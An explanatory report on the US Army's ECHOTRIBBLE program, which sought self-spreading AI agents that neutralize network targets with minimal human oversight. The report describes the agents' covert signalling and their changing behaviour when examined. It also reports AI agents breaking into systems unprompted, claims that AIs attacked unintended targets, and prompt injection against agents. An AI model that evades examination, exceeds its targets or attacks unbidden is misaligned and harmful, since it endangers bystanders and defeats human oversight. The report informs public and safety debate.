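# What the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE documents asked industry to build

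## The Army command, its contracting partner and the documents

ECHOTRIBBLE is the code name of a US Army program to obtain software that finds its own way through an adversary's computer networks and disables targets there. The software would consist of AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published by the news site The Intercept on 19 October 2026, brought the program to public attention by describing papers meant for potential contractors of US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER). Much of the attention was due to the timing, because the Army was asking industry for an ability that AI agents had recently shown without being told to attack anything. In the months before, they had broken into computers of the Australian government and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Army Cyber Command Plans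 ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of the article on the blog Bot Mutiny, lists both incidents among those Biddle mentions alongside the Army's plan.

### Four terms

The program has a second name, the "Agentic C2 Framework Tool", which Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, quotes from the website of the nonprofit that gathers proposals for ARCYBER. "Agentic" refers to AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model, often the kind of language model behind a chatbot, to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot can suggest a restaurant, while an agent using the same model can compare two people's calendars, book the table and send the invitations. The person who sets the goal does not spell out the steps, which makes an agent useful but also makes its actions hard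 to predict.

"C2" is short for command and control, which in computer security means the link through which operators direct software on remote machines and receive its reports. An office IT department uses such a link to send an update to every laptop overnight and see in the morning which machines failed to install it. Intruders keep a hidden link of the same kind to computers they have broken into. Security specialists use "C2 framework" to mean a package that manages many such links from one console, so an agentic C2 framework would presumably hand part of the operator's job to AI.

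In Biddle's own comparison, ECHOTRIBBLE works "almost like a computer worm". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help.

An air-gapped system is a computer or network that its owner deliberately keeps disconnected from other networks. A small example is an old laptop that holds tax records, with the wireless switched off and files moved to it only by USB stick. Military and industrial sites take the same precaution with machines they cannot risk exposing. Software that gets into an air-gapped system usually has no command-and-control link, so it can only follow the instructions it arrived with or make choices on the spot. The ability to make those choices is one reason a military hacking unit might want agents.

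### ARCYBER and its technology center

ARCYBER, the Army's part of US Cyber Command, has led the Army's operations in computer networks since 2010. Cyber Command directs such operations for all the armed services. ARCYBER protects computer systems at home and hacks military targets, though the Army says little about the hacking. Biddle writes that human soldiers, such as those in the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, have done most of this offensive work until now. ECHOTRIBBLE would move some of the attacks from soldiers to software.

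The command had already discussed its interest in agents publicly. On 12 October, a week before the article, its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, spoke about them at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that Eubank said an AI agent could complete in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. Eubank also said that ARCYBER uses AI to operate, secure, defend and attack networks. Most of his public examples were milder than attacking networks. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a group named Task Force Lexington had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, with roles such as network analyst. Cyber Protection Teams are defensive units. The main news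 on 19 October was therefore that ARCYBER wanted some agents for attack and had told companies what those agents should be able to do.

Pearl, writing for the technology site Gizmodo, mistakenly wrote that "Army Central Command", rather than Army Cyber Command, was seeking help from the private sector. The error looks accidental, since the same sentence ends by saying that "Cybercommand" did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. The nearest real name is US Army Central, the headquarters for Army forces in the Middle East and neighboring parts of Asia. It answers to US Central Command and has no known part in ECHOTRIBBLE.

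The Army Cyber Technology and Innovation Center (ArCTIC), an office within ARCYBER, runs the program jointly with the nonprofit, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. ArCTIC writes software for the Army and brings in software from outside. Its best-documented product, which is unrelated to attack, is a set of automatic security checks for new programs, described by Wills (2026) in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, an official Army story. The checks grew out of an officer's frustration in 2021, when a change to one line of code kept a COVID-19 contact-tracing app in security review for six months. With the checks in place, average approval time fell from seven months to two hours. Lt. Col. Brent Stone, who leads research and development at the center, said that software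 with a clean result counts as secure enough for most Army systems, at any level of classification.

The office buying ECHOTRIBBLE also builds security checks, but these offer only limited reassurance because they deal with whether a program is safe to install on the Army's own machines. Wills describes no test for how an agent behaves after it has left those machines and is in somebody else's network.

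ArCTIC has also looked for AI to take over work from its operators in at least one other project. In April 2026 the Army announced an event called "AI Effects at the Edge", which Intelligence Community News summarizes in *ARCYBER to host AI Effects at the Edge assessment event*. The center said in the announcement that its systems could not create and deploy "modular mission payloads" on their own. A payload is the part of a program that does the intended job once the program is in place. People had to build each one by hand, which was slow. ArCTIC therefore asked for a commercial platform with an AI model that would write the simpler payloads by itself and load them onto connected sensors.

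### The nonprofit in between

The nonprofit is the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC) in Augusta, Georgia, close to ARCYBER's headquarters at Fort Gordon. It opened in December 2020 as a hub of DEFENSEWERX, according to Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)*. Its stated mission is to help ARCYBER defend the Defense Department's network, develop new capabilities quickly and deliver "cyberspace effects", a military term that includes attacks. DEFENSEWERX, a nonprofit from Niceville, Florida, plays the same role for other military bodies, including the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Enlists DefenseWerx for Homeland Security Innovation Campaign*.

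CFIC works with ARCYBER under a partnership intermediary agreement. In this kind of agreement, a government body uses a nonprofit as its go-between with companies and universities, particularly small firms that have never sold anything to the military. According to ExecutiveGov, under the Department of Homeland Security's agreement with DEFENSEWERX, the nonprofit was to involve small businesses and educational institutions in developing technology and advise on how to bring the department's inventions to market. For ARCYBER, CFIC hosts the events, publishes the calls and passes messages between the Army and the bidders.

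It can also have a hand in choosing the winner. ArCTIC and CFIC together picked the ECHOTRIBBLE bid, Stanciuc reports from CFIC's website. A comparable call from 2025 left the choice to the Army office that wanted the product. That call was for an AI help desk on a network where military cyber units train, and Army Contracting Command's *Automated, Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Enabled Help Desk* (2025) sets out the schedule in detail:

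1. In June, companies, academics and officials met in person to work out what the Army lacked and what it should ask for.
2. In August, the call went out. Companies had until late September to send in a white paper, a written proposal of at most eight pages. They could put questions to the Army through an online form, and CFIC would email the answers.
3. A team picked by the Army office that wanted the product scored each paper from 0 to 5 on six criteria, such as technical approach, operational relevancy, and schedule and price.
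4. The best-placed companies each got an hour online to demonstrate what they had.
5. The office could then buy from one company, from several or from none. It could also choose a product that met only some of the requirements.

ECHOTRIBBLE has gone through much the same stages: an event in Augusta on 24 June 2026, white papers, online presentations and the choice of one bid in October. A call of this kind describes what an Army office would like, and the office may settle for less when it chooses a bid. This limits how much can be concluded from the request.

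The contracts at the end of the process are also unusual. The help-desk call provided for "other transaction" agreements, which the Army can sign without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. If the prototype succeeds, the Army may award the same company a production contract without a new competition. ArCTIC's April notice also sought agreements outside the regulation. In a further call for the training network, CFIC was to be the contracting party, according to HigherGov's *Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE) Assessment Event*, which suggests that the winning company would have signed with the nonprofit rather than the Army. ECHOTRIBBLE could use either arrangement.

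CFIC also has some contact with the soldiers who do the hacking. AvengerCon, a yearly security conference, started in 2016 as an internal training event in one company of the 781st Military Intelligence Battalion, part of the 780th Brigade. Volunteers from the federal government now run it with CFIC, according to DVIDS, the military's media service.

### Which papers are public

Press accounts disagree about whether the documents were leaked or public. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* (2026) calls them "leaked official documents". Pearl calls them publicly available and adds that the project is not a top-secret one run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each description fits some of the documents. Stanciuc, who had not seen the papers The Intercept obtained, went through CFIC's website and distinguished the material there from those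 papers.

| Document | What it contains | Where it is | Who has reported on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIC's page for the June event | A short description of the tool and the conditions it must work in | Public on CFIC's site | Stanciuc and Pearl quote it |
| CFIC's page for the October assessment event | The number of proposals and the progress of the selection | Public on CFIC's site | Stanciuc and Pearl |
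| Summary of the June event | The tool's purpose and a list of who attended | Public on CFIC's site | Stanciuc quotes it; Pearl links to it |
| Slides from the June event | A worked example of the software spreading, and a timetable | Public on CFIC's site | Stanciuc and Biddle |
| Question-and-answer paper for vendors | The Army's answers on the tool's mission and on what "neutralizing" means | Known only through The Intercept | Biddle |

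All the public papers appear to have been released deliberately. The event summary lists 43 attendees from 29 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and an Air Force cyber squadron. The 2025 help-desk call was marked as cleared for release to anyone, so CFIC had published openly before.

Readers can also check some of The Intercept's reporting against the public papers. Biddle quotes an ARCYBER document that describes the tool as capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets", and Stanciuc found the same words in the public event summary. Bot Mutiny relays an example from the article in which the software lands on a laptop and makes copies of itself to suit an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. Stanciuc found the same example, including the Windows version, in the slides on CFIC's site. The demand for "minimal human oversight",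 perhaps the most quoted phrase, appears on the public page for the June event.

The question-and-answer paper is not on the website, but one reporter, Biddle, has described it. In it, the Army told vendors that ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and that neutralizing a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The paper may well be missing because CFIC emailed the answers to bidders, as it planned to do in the help-desk case. Biddle's other quotations closely match the public papers, which is a good reason to trust him on this one.

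The passages quoted from the public papers refer to "threats" as well as "targets", and a threat could be an intruder in the Army's own network or a machine in someone else's. The explicit statement that the tool is mainly for attack comes from the paper that only The Intercept has reported seeing. ARCYBER did not answer the site's questions.

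## What the documents asked the software to do

The most detailed list of requirements is in another public document, a notice that ARCYBER posted in July 2026 on SAM.gov, the US government's website for contract opportunities. MadRobot's *The US Army wants AI agents that hack its enemies* (2026), an article on a small AI news blog, quotes the notice at length. Both the notice and a paper for contractors that Biddle quotes describe a tool "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures". The notice's phrases about neutralizing targets, human oversight and air-gapped systems also match what other reporters found, so the blog is a reasonable source for the parts of the notice that nobody else quotes.

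Two of the most repeated descriptions of ECHOTRIBBLE are that it resembles a worm and that it would self-destruct. Both are Biddle's, and no report quotes the Army using either term. The Army's own wording is often milder or vaguer. An operation would need the requested features in roughly this order:

| Step | The Army's words | Document | What reporters add in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
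| Arriving on a first machine | None quoted | None | The software lands on a laptop (Stanciuc), or someone uploads it there (Bot Mutiny) |
| Finding other devices | "identifies other potential targets" | June slides | The devices share the laptop's network (Stanciuc) |
| Copying itself | "produces a replica of itself tailored specifically for" three devices | June slides | The software replicates across operating systems (Tom's Hardware) |
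| Moving on | "safe, rule-bound propagation" | July notice | The software hops from device to device, almost like a worm (Biddle) |
| Recognizing the target | "identified threats/targets" | July notice and June event summary | Triggers set in advance dictate what and where to attack (Bot Mutiny) |
| Neutralizing it | "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target" | Question-and-answer paper | None |
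| Reporting back | "covert, low-bandwidth" signals | July notice | The agents report as little as possible and conceal what they must send (Bot Mutiny) |
| Removing itself | "policy-driven cleanup and recovery routines" | July notice | The agents self-destruct, ideally without the target noticing (Bot Mutiny) |

### Arriving on the first machine

The example in the June slides begins with the software already on a laptop, and no report covers how it got there. An Army hacker who had broken into the laptop could install it, or a spy could plug in a USB stick. Getting in is often a large part of a hacking operation, so people might still do much of the work before the software took over. However, the software would have to break into each later device itself.

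ARCYBER wanted the tool to work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", which have different requirements. "Contested" is a military term for a place where an opponent is actively working against you. In a computer network, it suggests defenders who look for intruders and try to remove them.

"Cloud-native" systems run on rented computers in large data centers. Customers often rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that other software creates and deletes as demand changes. An online shop might run on 50 of them during a sale and on five the next morning. An intruder's program on one of the 45 deleted machines would be deleted too, so the intruder has a practical reason to want more than one copy.

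Reporters differ most over the air-gapped systems. Biddle writes that the software would be "hitting targets in the cloud as well as those on 'air-gapped' systems", a description Pearl quotes in full. Readers could easily take this to mean that the software would jump by itself from a connected network to a disconnected one. Antipov (2026), in *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, interprets the public requirements more narrowly. He thinks the software only has to work inside an air-gapped system after somebody has delivered it there.

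On Antipov's reading, a person would carry the software into, for example, a power station whose control computers have no outside connection, and it would then find its own way among those computers. On the more dramatic reading, it would start in the power company's ordinary office network and find some way across to the control computers. Antipov's reading has better support, because no quoted passage mentions crossing a gap, and MadRobot also describes software that the Army could deploy in such systems. Biddle's sentence is compatible with Antipov's reading too, since software carried into the station can still hit a target there.

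### The laptop, the iPad and the two computers

In the slides' example, ECHOTRIBBLE searches the laptop's network, finds the iPad, the Apple desktop and the Windows 11 PC, and makes a copy of itself for each of them. The copies have to differ because a program built for one kind of device, such as a Windows PC, usually will not run on another, such as an iPad. ECHOTRIBBLE could carry versions that programmers had prepared, or it could use an AI model to write a new version when it found a new device. The quoted words, "tailored specifically for", could describe either method.

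The Army asked for a "modular" agent, meaning one that operators assemble from interchangeable parts, which suggests that it wanted versions prepared in advance. Programmers could test these before an operation, but they wouldn't work on a device that nobody had foreseen. Software written during the operation could adapt to such a device, but without prior testing. At its April event, ArCTIC had asked for AI that writes simple payloads, but it is unclear whether it wanted the same thing inside an adversary's network.

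The example also goes beyond the July notice by including an iPad. According to MadRobot, the notice asked for an agent that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. The PC runs Windows and the Apple desktop runs macOS, but the iPad runs none of the three. Apple also tightly controls which programs an iPad will run, which makes it the hardest of the three devices to run outside software on. Linux runs a large share of the world's servers but is missing from the example. Perhaps the devices were chosen simply because everyone in the room would recognize them. If so, the example is weak evidence that the Army needs the tool to attack iPads, or of the intended targets in general.

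The slides are also unclear about what a target is. They call the three devices "other potential targets" as soon as the software finds them, before anything has shown that they matter to the Army. The iPad might hold what the Army is after, or it might only be a way to reach the PC. The word seems to cover any device that the software could reach, whereas in the ordinary military sense it covers only a device that the Army intends to attack.

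### Moving on

Biddle's comparison with a worm fits the example in the slides, but an ordinary worm tends to copy itself to every machine it can get into. The Army asked instead for "safe, rule-bound propagation", or spreading of copies. MadRobot explains that the software was to move only on "configured conditions or predefined triggers".

This wording matters because it is the only limit on copying that any report quotes, and The Intercept's account, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, does not include it. "Rule-bound" fairly clearly means that the operators would set conditions and the software would spread only when they were met. "Safe" is much less clear. It might mean that the copying should not harm computers unrelated to the target, or equally that it should not crash machines or alert their owners, which is what an attacker would mean by "safe".

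Reporters also disagree about what "predefined triggers" do. According to MadRobot, they control when the software may spread, while according to Bot Mutiny, they determine what and where it attacks. Antipov writes that an operator can set conditions for the target and for when the software begins to act. If the Army wanted to shut down one mail server at midnight, the kind of trigger MadRobot describes might allow the software to copy itself only within the server's building. Bot Mutiny's would specify the server, and Antipov's could also specify the hour.

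All three accounts may be right, because the phrase could appear in more than one document and one set of triggers could do all these jobs. But they would lead to different opinions of the request. Readers who know the phrase only from The Intercept's account learn that the Army can aim the software at the start, but not that it also asked for some restraint on the way, as the notice shows. The notice is the better guide here, since MadRobot quotes the phrase with the words around it.

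### Recognizing the target

The phrase "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" is awkward because software has no need to identify something that somebody has already identified. It may mean that people choose the target and the software locates it. Biddle seems to read it this way, since he describes software that moves along "until it finds the Army's quarry".

The other possibility is that the software decides what counts as a threat. The page for the June event has a shorter version of the phrase, which Pearl quotes as "identifying and neutralizing threats". Without the word "identified", the phrase no longer suggests that a person has already chosen the threats. Antipov also found that the public requirements call for the agent to notice changes around it and detect anomalies. An anomaly is activity that departs from the usual pattern, such as an office computer that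 starts sending large files at three in the morning. Looking for anomalies is a standard way to find an intruder whom nobody has yet identified.

The two possibilities would require quite different software. Finding a known server mostly means comparing what is on the network with a description. Deciding that an unknown machine is a threat takes judgment, and an error could lead to an attack on something no person selected. If the triggers do dictate what to attack, they suggest the simpler task, at least for offensive missions. But the Army may have wanted both, with a target list for offense and anomaly detection for defense. The phrase may also just be clumsy, and its writer may not have had the distinction in mind.

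### Neutralizing it

The question-and-answer paper lists three kinds of neutralizing: temporary disabling, permanent disabling and deletion. Their effects could differ greatly. With temporary disabling, a server that directs air-defense radar might go down for an hour while aircraft pass and then work again. If the software deleted the server's programs instead, the radar crew would need backups to restore them.

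The last part of the definition, "deleting the threat from the target", is hard to reconcile with the rest. In "threats/targets" the two words look interchangeable, but here the target seems to be a computer and the threat something on it, such as a program or a file. The phrase would fit the defensive job of removing a virus from an infected machine. For an attack, it could mean deleting only what makes an adversary's computer dangerous, such as the program that guides its missiles. That would be narrower than wiping the whole computer, though the sentence doesn't rule out wiping.

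The Army's phrase "primarily focused" on offensive missions, from the same paper, does not rule out defensive use, and MadRobot describes the July notice's language as mostly defensive. Much of the software could serve both purposes. To delete an intruder's program from the Army's own network, the software would need to move between machines, recognize its target and remove it, as it would in an attack.

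Neither the definition nor the other requirements that reporters quote mention spying. Much government hacking aims to copy secret files and leave the computers running, but the Army described ECHOTRIBBLE as software for putting things out of action. The list of outcomes may be incomplete, though, because Biddle writes that neutralizing "could include" them.

### Reporting back and staying hidden

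A "C2 framework" normally gives operators a steady view of their software and a way to direct it, but the Army asked for one with sparser communication. The notice provides for "covert, low-bandwidth" signals, which carry little information and are hard for defenders to notice. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the agents would send little back and conceal any outside transmissions they had to make. Biddle's description of the software as stealthy is his own wording, but the Army's text clearly supports it.

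The Army also wanted the software to hide from the owners of the machines it was on. MadRobot reports that the notice lists several ways to avoid detection and that the Army wanted software that could tell when somebody was examining it. The software would then change its behavior or shut down, so that a defender who had caught a copy would have trouble finding out what it was for. Antipov adds that the program should use few of a machine's resources, which also helps it hide because people tend to investigate a computer that has suddenly become slow.

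Each message gives defenders a chance to discover the operation, but with few messages the Army's operators know little about where the software is or what it has done. If the software were inside an air-gapped system, they would probably know nothing until the operation was over. A commander who needs a radar station disabled before sending aircraft past it would want to know that the attack had worked. A short signal could confirm that, but it would not explain what else had happened.

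### Removing itself

The Army's phrase, "policy-driven cleanup and recovery routines", is broader than "self-destruct", which suggests a single event at the end of the job. "Policy-driven" presumably means operators set the conditions in advance, so the software might also remove itself after a certain date or when it is about to be discovered. "Cleanup" fits deleting the software and its traces.

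"Recovery" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the software repairs itself after a fault, which would be nearly the opposite of self-destruction, or it could mean restoring a machine to its earlier state. Temporarily disabling a target would require this kind of restoration. If the software did this itself, it would have to stay on the machine until the agreed time and delete itself only afterwards.

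Copying makes removal more complicated. In the laptop example, the software ends up on four devices, and at most a few of them are likely to be the real target. If the copy on the Windows PC does the job and deletes itself, the copies on the laptop, the iPad and the Apple desktop need some way to detect that the job is over. The PC copy could send them a message first, but messages can expose the software. All four could delete themselves at a set time, but the job might not be finished by then. No quoted passage deals with this choice.

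According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept reported that the agents would ideally remove themselves undetected. If the target stopped working, its owner would surely notice, but might mistake the attack for an ordinary breakdown.

### How much the software decides for itself

The Intercept quotes "Self-Directed Behavior" as one of the requirements. The capital letters suggest a heading or the name of a feature. MadRobot lists self-directed behavior as a feature from the notice, with the fairly modest description "configurable rule-based or prompt-driven logic for autonomous task execution".

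"Rule-based" logic follows instructions that programmers write in advance for particular situations, such as a thermostat's rule to turn on the heating below 18 degrees. "Prompt-driven" logic presumably means that an operator gives a language model a goal in ordinary words and the model works out the steps. The model can then handle situations that no rule covers, but it might also do something that the operator would never have allowed.

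Because the Army wrote "or", a company could apparently offer a tool that uses only fixed rules. MadRobot describes the AI as optional, with small language models that run locally as one possibility. A tool without a language model would still be a self-spreading weapon, but it would hardly match the headlines about AI agents. But the Army named the product an "Agentic" framework and wanted it to move through networks "autonomously". A company that offered only fixed rules would have had to explain how they could work on a network its programmers had never seen. Most bidders probably proposed some use of AI.

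The mention of small models makes sense because large language models run in data centers, which software on an air-gapped computer cannot contact, while a small model can run on an ordinary machine. Even a small model often takes up hundreds of megabytes or more, which is a lot to move quietly in a program that should use few resources. The software could leave the model on one machine and send only simple copies to the others, or do without a model where space was short. As far as the quotations show, the Army left such choices to the bidders.

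The Army wrote that the tool "must" do all of this with "minimal human oversight," so a product that needed constant instructions would not meet the request. Minimal oversight is still some oversight, but the quoted text does not specify how much. A soldier might approve the whole operation at the start, or might also have to confirm the final attack. Either could count as minimal compared with today's practice, in which people do most of the work at the keyboard.

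### What the text leaves open

Several reporters have looked at the public papers, so if none of them mentions a rule on some point, the papers may well lack one. But the question-and-answer paper may contain answers that Biddle did not quote. Stanciuc reports from CFIC's website that a statement of work will follow once a company is chosen, so some details may also come later.

The document appears to leave the choice of AI model open. The notice permits rules or prompts and makes small language models optional. No report mentions a named model, a preferred developer, or a required level of ability.

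The reports quote no passage that names a country, a type of computer or a kind of organization as a target. They also quote no list of things the software must leave alone, such as hospitals or the computers of neutral countries. The documents themselves may include either. An Army office would have good reason to keep a list of intended targets out of a public notice, but that reason applies less to a list of exclusions, which would reveal little about its plans.

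The term "rule-bound" implies that rules would limit the copying, and the operators would apparently write them for each mission. No report gives a maximum number of copies, a boundary that the software may not cross or a date after which it must stop. It is also unclear whether a copy may make further copies. The slides show the software copying itself from one machine to three others. If each new copy made three more, the software would be on 40 machines after three rounds.

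The quoted text does not cover what happens if the software fails to remove itself. A copy on an iPad that is switched off cannot delete itself, and it could start running again when the owner turns the iPad back on. The "recovery routines" might handle such cases, but the phrase is too vague to tell. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept asked ARCYBER how it would prevent the software from causing accidental damage and got no answer.

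The reports do not specify who may stop an operation or whether the software must obey an order to stop. The plan included some communication with operators through hidden signals, but MadRobot describes these as going from the software to its operators, and an order to stop would have to go the other way. An order could reach an air-gapped system only if somebody carried it in, so any limit there would have to be built into the software from the start.

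Finally, no report describes how the Army would decide that the software works. The October presentations let officials compare companies, but that is different from testing a finished tool on a network its makers have not seen. A useful test would count both the targets the software disabled and the wrong machines it touched. The Army also asked for software that changes its behavior under examination, and such software might behave differently for the Army's own testers. They would need a way to turn that function off, and would then be testing a slightly different program from the one the Army planned to use.

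## Three readings of the request

People who have read much the same documents disagree about how to interpret ECHOTRIBBLE. US military leaders have argued in general for fast, autonomous software, and their argument would apply to a tool like this. Several experts on AI and security think building it would be dangerous. Some journalists see it mainly as an early purchase that has not yet produced results.

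### The military case for speed and autonomy

ARCYBER has not defended the program in public, and it did not answer The Intercept's questions. The military case below therefore relies on officials' statements about AI in general or about defending networks, none of which mentions ECHOTRIBBLE.

The officials' reading starts with the need for speed. On 27 April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior executives from technology companies to the Pentagon to work through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a scenario in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods as it went, and human defenders could not keep up. Eubank, ARCYBER's commander, concluded that "speed wins, scale decides". He wanted the Army to identify the tasks that must happen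 at machine speed and give those to AI. One result was Project Griffin, which an Army official described to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The project is meant to let detection agents respond to attacks by themselves, perhaps with a human operator alongside.

The worry also has a real case behind it. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. Someone had given Anthropic's model Claude freely available hacking tools, and it got into several networks at once with little human direction, despite mistakes in its reasoning. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point but speak only for themselves, argue that defenders now have to react to attacks that advance as fast as a language model can produce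 text. They add that if US organizations hold back until they can oversee such agents properly, their adversaries "face no comparable constraint".

All of this concerns defense, and Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that officials said the April exercise was not about using AI to attack. But the argument extends fairly naturally to offense. Dotterrer and colleagues expect that defensive agents may soon be as fast as offensive ones. A soldier typing commands into a network guarded by such agents might lose access before finishing the first task.

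Lt. Gen. Lori Reynolds, a former head of the Marine Corps' cyber command, has given another reason to take the initiative. US forces already practice persistent engagement, which means confronting adversaries in cyberspace continuously, not only after an attack. Reynolds said that this approach assumed few sophisticated adversaries and that AI would strain it, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). She still wanted US forces to be "sparring as far away from our territory as we can". If AI gives many more groups the skill to attack, there may be too few soldiers to confront each of them manually.

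The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* describes AI that ARCYBER already uses to search network data for threats, leaving the soldier to decide how to respond. Eubank wants AI to do more. "It's not just about augmenting the human," he said after the exercise, according to Axios, warning that otherwise the Army would be further behind than it believes. He also said he had expected AI agents of this quality to be 12 to 18 months away.

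Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the broadest version of this case in a strategy he signed on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It was one of three AI memoranda from that day, and a speech followed on 12 January, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and he told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. On this view, an imperfectly aligned tool can still be the safer choice if the alternative is an adversary getting a better one first.

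The strategy affects anyone who buys AI for the military. Hegseth listed testing, certification and contracting among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that in the speech he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He also wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

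The strategy names seven leading projects, and ECHOTRIBBLE is not one of them. One of the seven, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth also ordered each military department to pick at least three more projects to push at the same pace, but nobody has reported whether the Army picked ECHOTRIBBLE. Even so, Pearl thinks Hegseth had "something like this in mind" in January.

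The demand for air-gapped systems in the July notice that MadRobot quotes implies another argument for autonomy, which has little to do with speed. Software that cannot receive instructions from its operators has to either choose its own actions or stop, and an Army that needs the mission to succeed will not want it to stop. Officials do not seem to have made this argument publicly.

In response to the worry about civilians, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, told Axios that existing military rules already govern the choice of targets, so AI does not need new ones. He said the command would know about a country's hospitals and schools before training a model to hack the whole country, and would then check that the model behaved as intended. He accepted some risk because part of the military's purpose is to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous", but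 he ruled out releasing a tool with no human in the loop. Eubank has likewise said that humans remain responsible for all risk, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*.

### The case that the request is dangerous

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, objects to the whole idea. He told Biddle that "making autonomous AI systems with a mandate to 'neutralize threats' is incredibly dangerous", given the ways current AI is known to fail. His opposition extends beyond this program, as he founded Evitable, an organization that wants a moratorium on AI development.

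He gave two examples of these failures. "We've seen AI systems knowingly attack systems that were not intended targets," he said, and he added that AIs in simulations had been willing to kill to achieve their goals. The word "knowingly" matters because a more accurate target list would fix the problem if an agent had been given the wrong address, but it will not help much if the agent can tell that a computer is off limits and attacks it anyway. The mandate Krueger raised makes this worse. Nobody had told the agents in the recent break-ins that Biddle lists to attack anything, whereas attacking would be the job of ECHOTRIBBLE's agents.

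Hyrum Anderson worries more about third parties whose systems lie between the Army and its target. He runs Abundant, an AI security firm, and previously worked on cybersecurity at Microsoft and for the US government. He is willing to believe that the software would work. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked The Intercept, in remarks that Bot Mutiny relays. He gave the example of the software taking down a US water utility as it passes through, because the adversary has "staged its command and control" there.

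The example depends on hackers' common habit of breaking into somebody else's computer and sending commands through it, instead of attacking from their own. If a foreign unit did this to a water utility, one of the utility's servers would relay orders to the unit's software around the world. An agent tracing those orders back towards the foreign unit would reach the utility's server first, and might damage it while passing through. The agent might also identify the server as the threat, with some technical justification, because the server would be part of the adversary's network. The people who depend on that server for clean water would be Americans with no part in the conflict.

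Anderson added that many organizations, including small businesses, law firms and some that run critical infrastructure, have no cybersecurity professional on staff. He fears that the software could hit them directly or catch them in the "blast radius". An adversary can easily hide in such an organization, and its staff would struggle to notice an Army agent or repair what the agent breaks.

Bot Mutiny reports that William Marcellino, a senior behavioral scientist at the research institute RAND who studies military AI, thinks current public AI technology lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a human soldier recognize a bad idea. For example, a soldier ordered to shut down a server might find that it also handles a city's ambulance calls. The orders may not mention ambulances, but the soldier knows what happens when nobody can call one, and will probably stop and ask. On Marcellino's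 account, an AI agent might not realize it should ask.

He also pointed to the scaffolding, the ordinary software around an AI model that gives it tools, limits its access and checks what it does. Scaffolding could, for example, block any command to a machine unless the command is on an approved list. Marcellino said that if people give a goal to powerful machines with no judgment, and the scaffolding is poor, there is a real chance that the machines will pursue the goal in a way their operators did not intend. His position is more conditional than Krueger's because it leaves open that good scaffolding could make up for some of the missing judgment, though its builders would have to anticipate cases like the ambulances. Biddle similarly concludes that the risk will probably depend on whether the Army can and will impose guardrails, and he notes that AI companies have found it hard to restrict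 their own agents.

Dotterrer and colleagues accept much of the military case, but their paper also offers an argument missing from these three critics' published quotations. A language model takes in everything as one stream of text, so it has no dependable way to distinguish a command it should obey from a document it should only read. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model will process. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past 12 recently published defenses against such attacks, with success rates above 90%. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that used a language model would be reading files on the adversary's machines, where the adversary could leave instructions for it, perhaps to go back and attack the Americans.

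The paper calls the gap between what agents can do and how well people can control them a "control deficit". It argues for research to close the gap without giving up the advantages of agents. It does not argue that the Army should stay out of the field.

### The case that this is an early and fairly open purchase

Pearl, in Gizmodo, takes the documents as evidence of an ambition. He writes that it is "not at all clear" that the Army has got any AI hacking tools out of the project, and the subheading places ECHOTRIBBLE in "the whitepaper phase". Shortly afterwards, Stanciuc reported that the Army had picked a bid, but that does not show that the Army has a tool.

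On this reading, the alarming phrases in the documents describe what the Army would like to have. Companies replied with white papers about what they hope to supply, and they have good reason to be optimistic in a sales pitch. Biddle writes that ARCYBER "is developing a platform" to turn agents into autonomous weapons, although he also calls the program "nascent". A reader who shares Pearl's view would say that "nascent" fits the evidence better.

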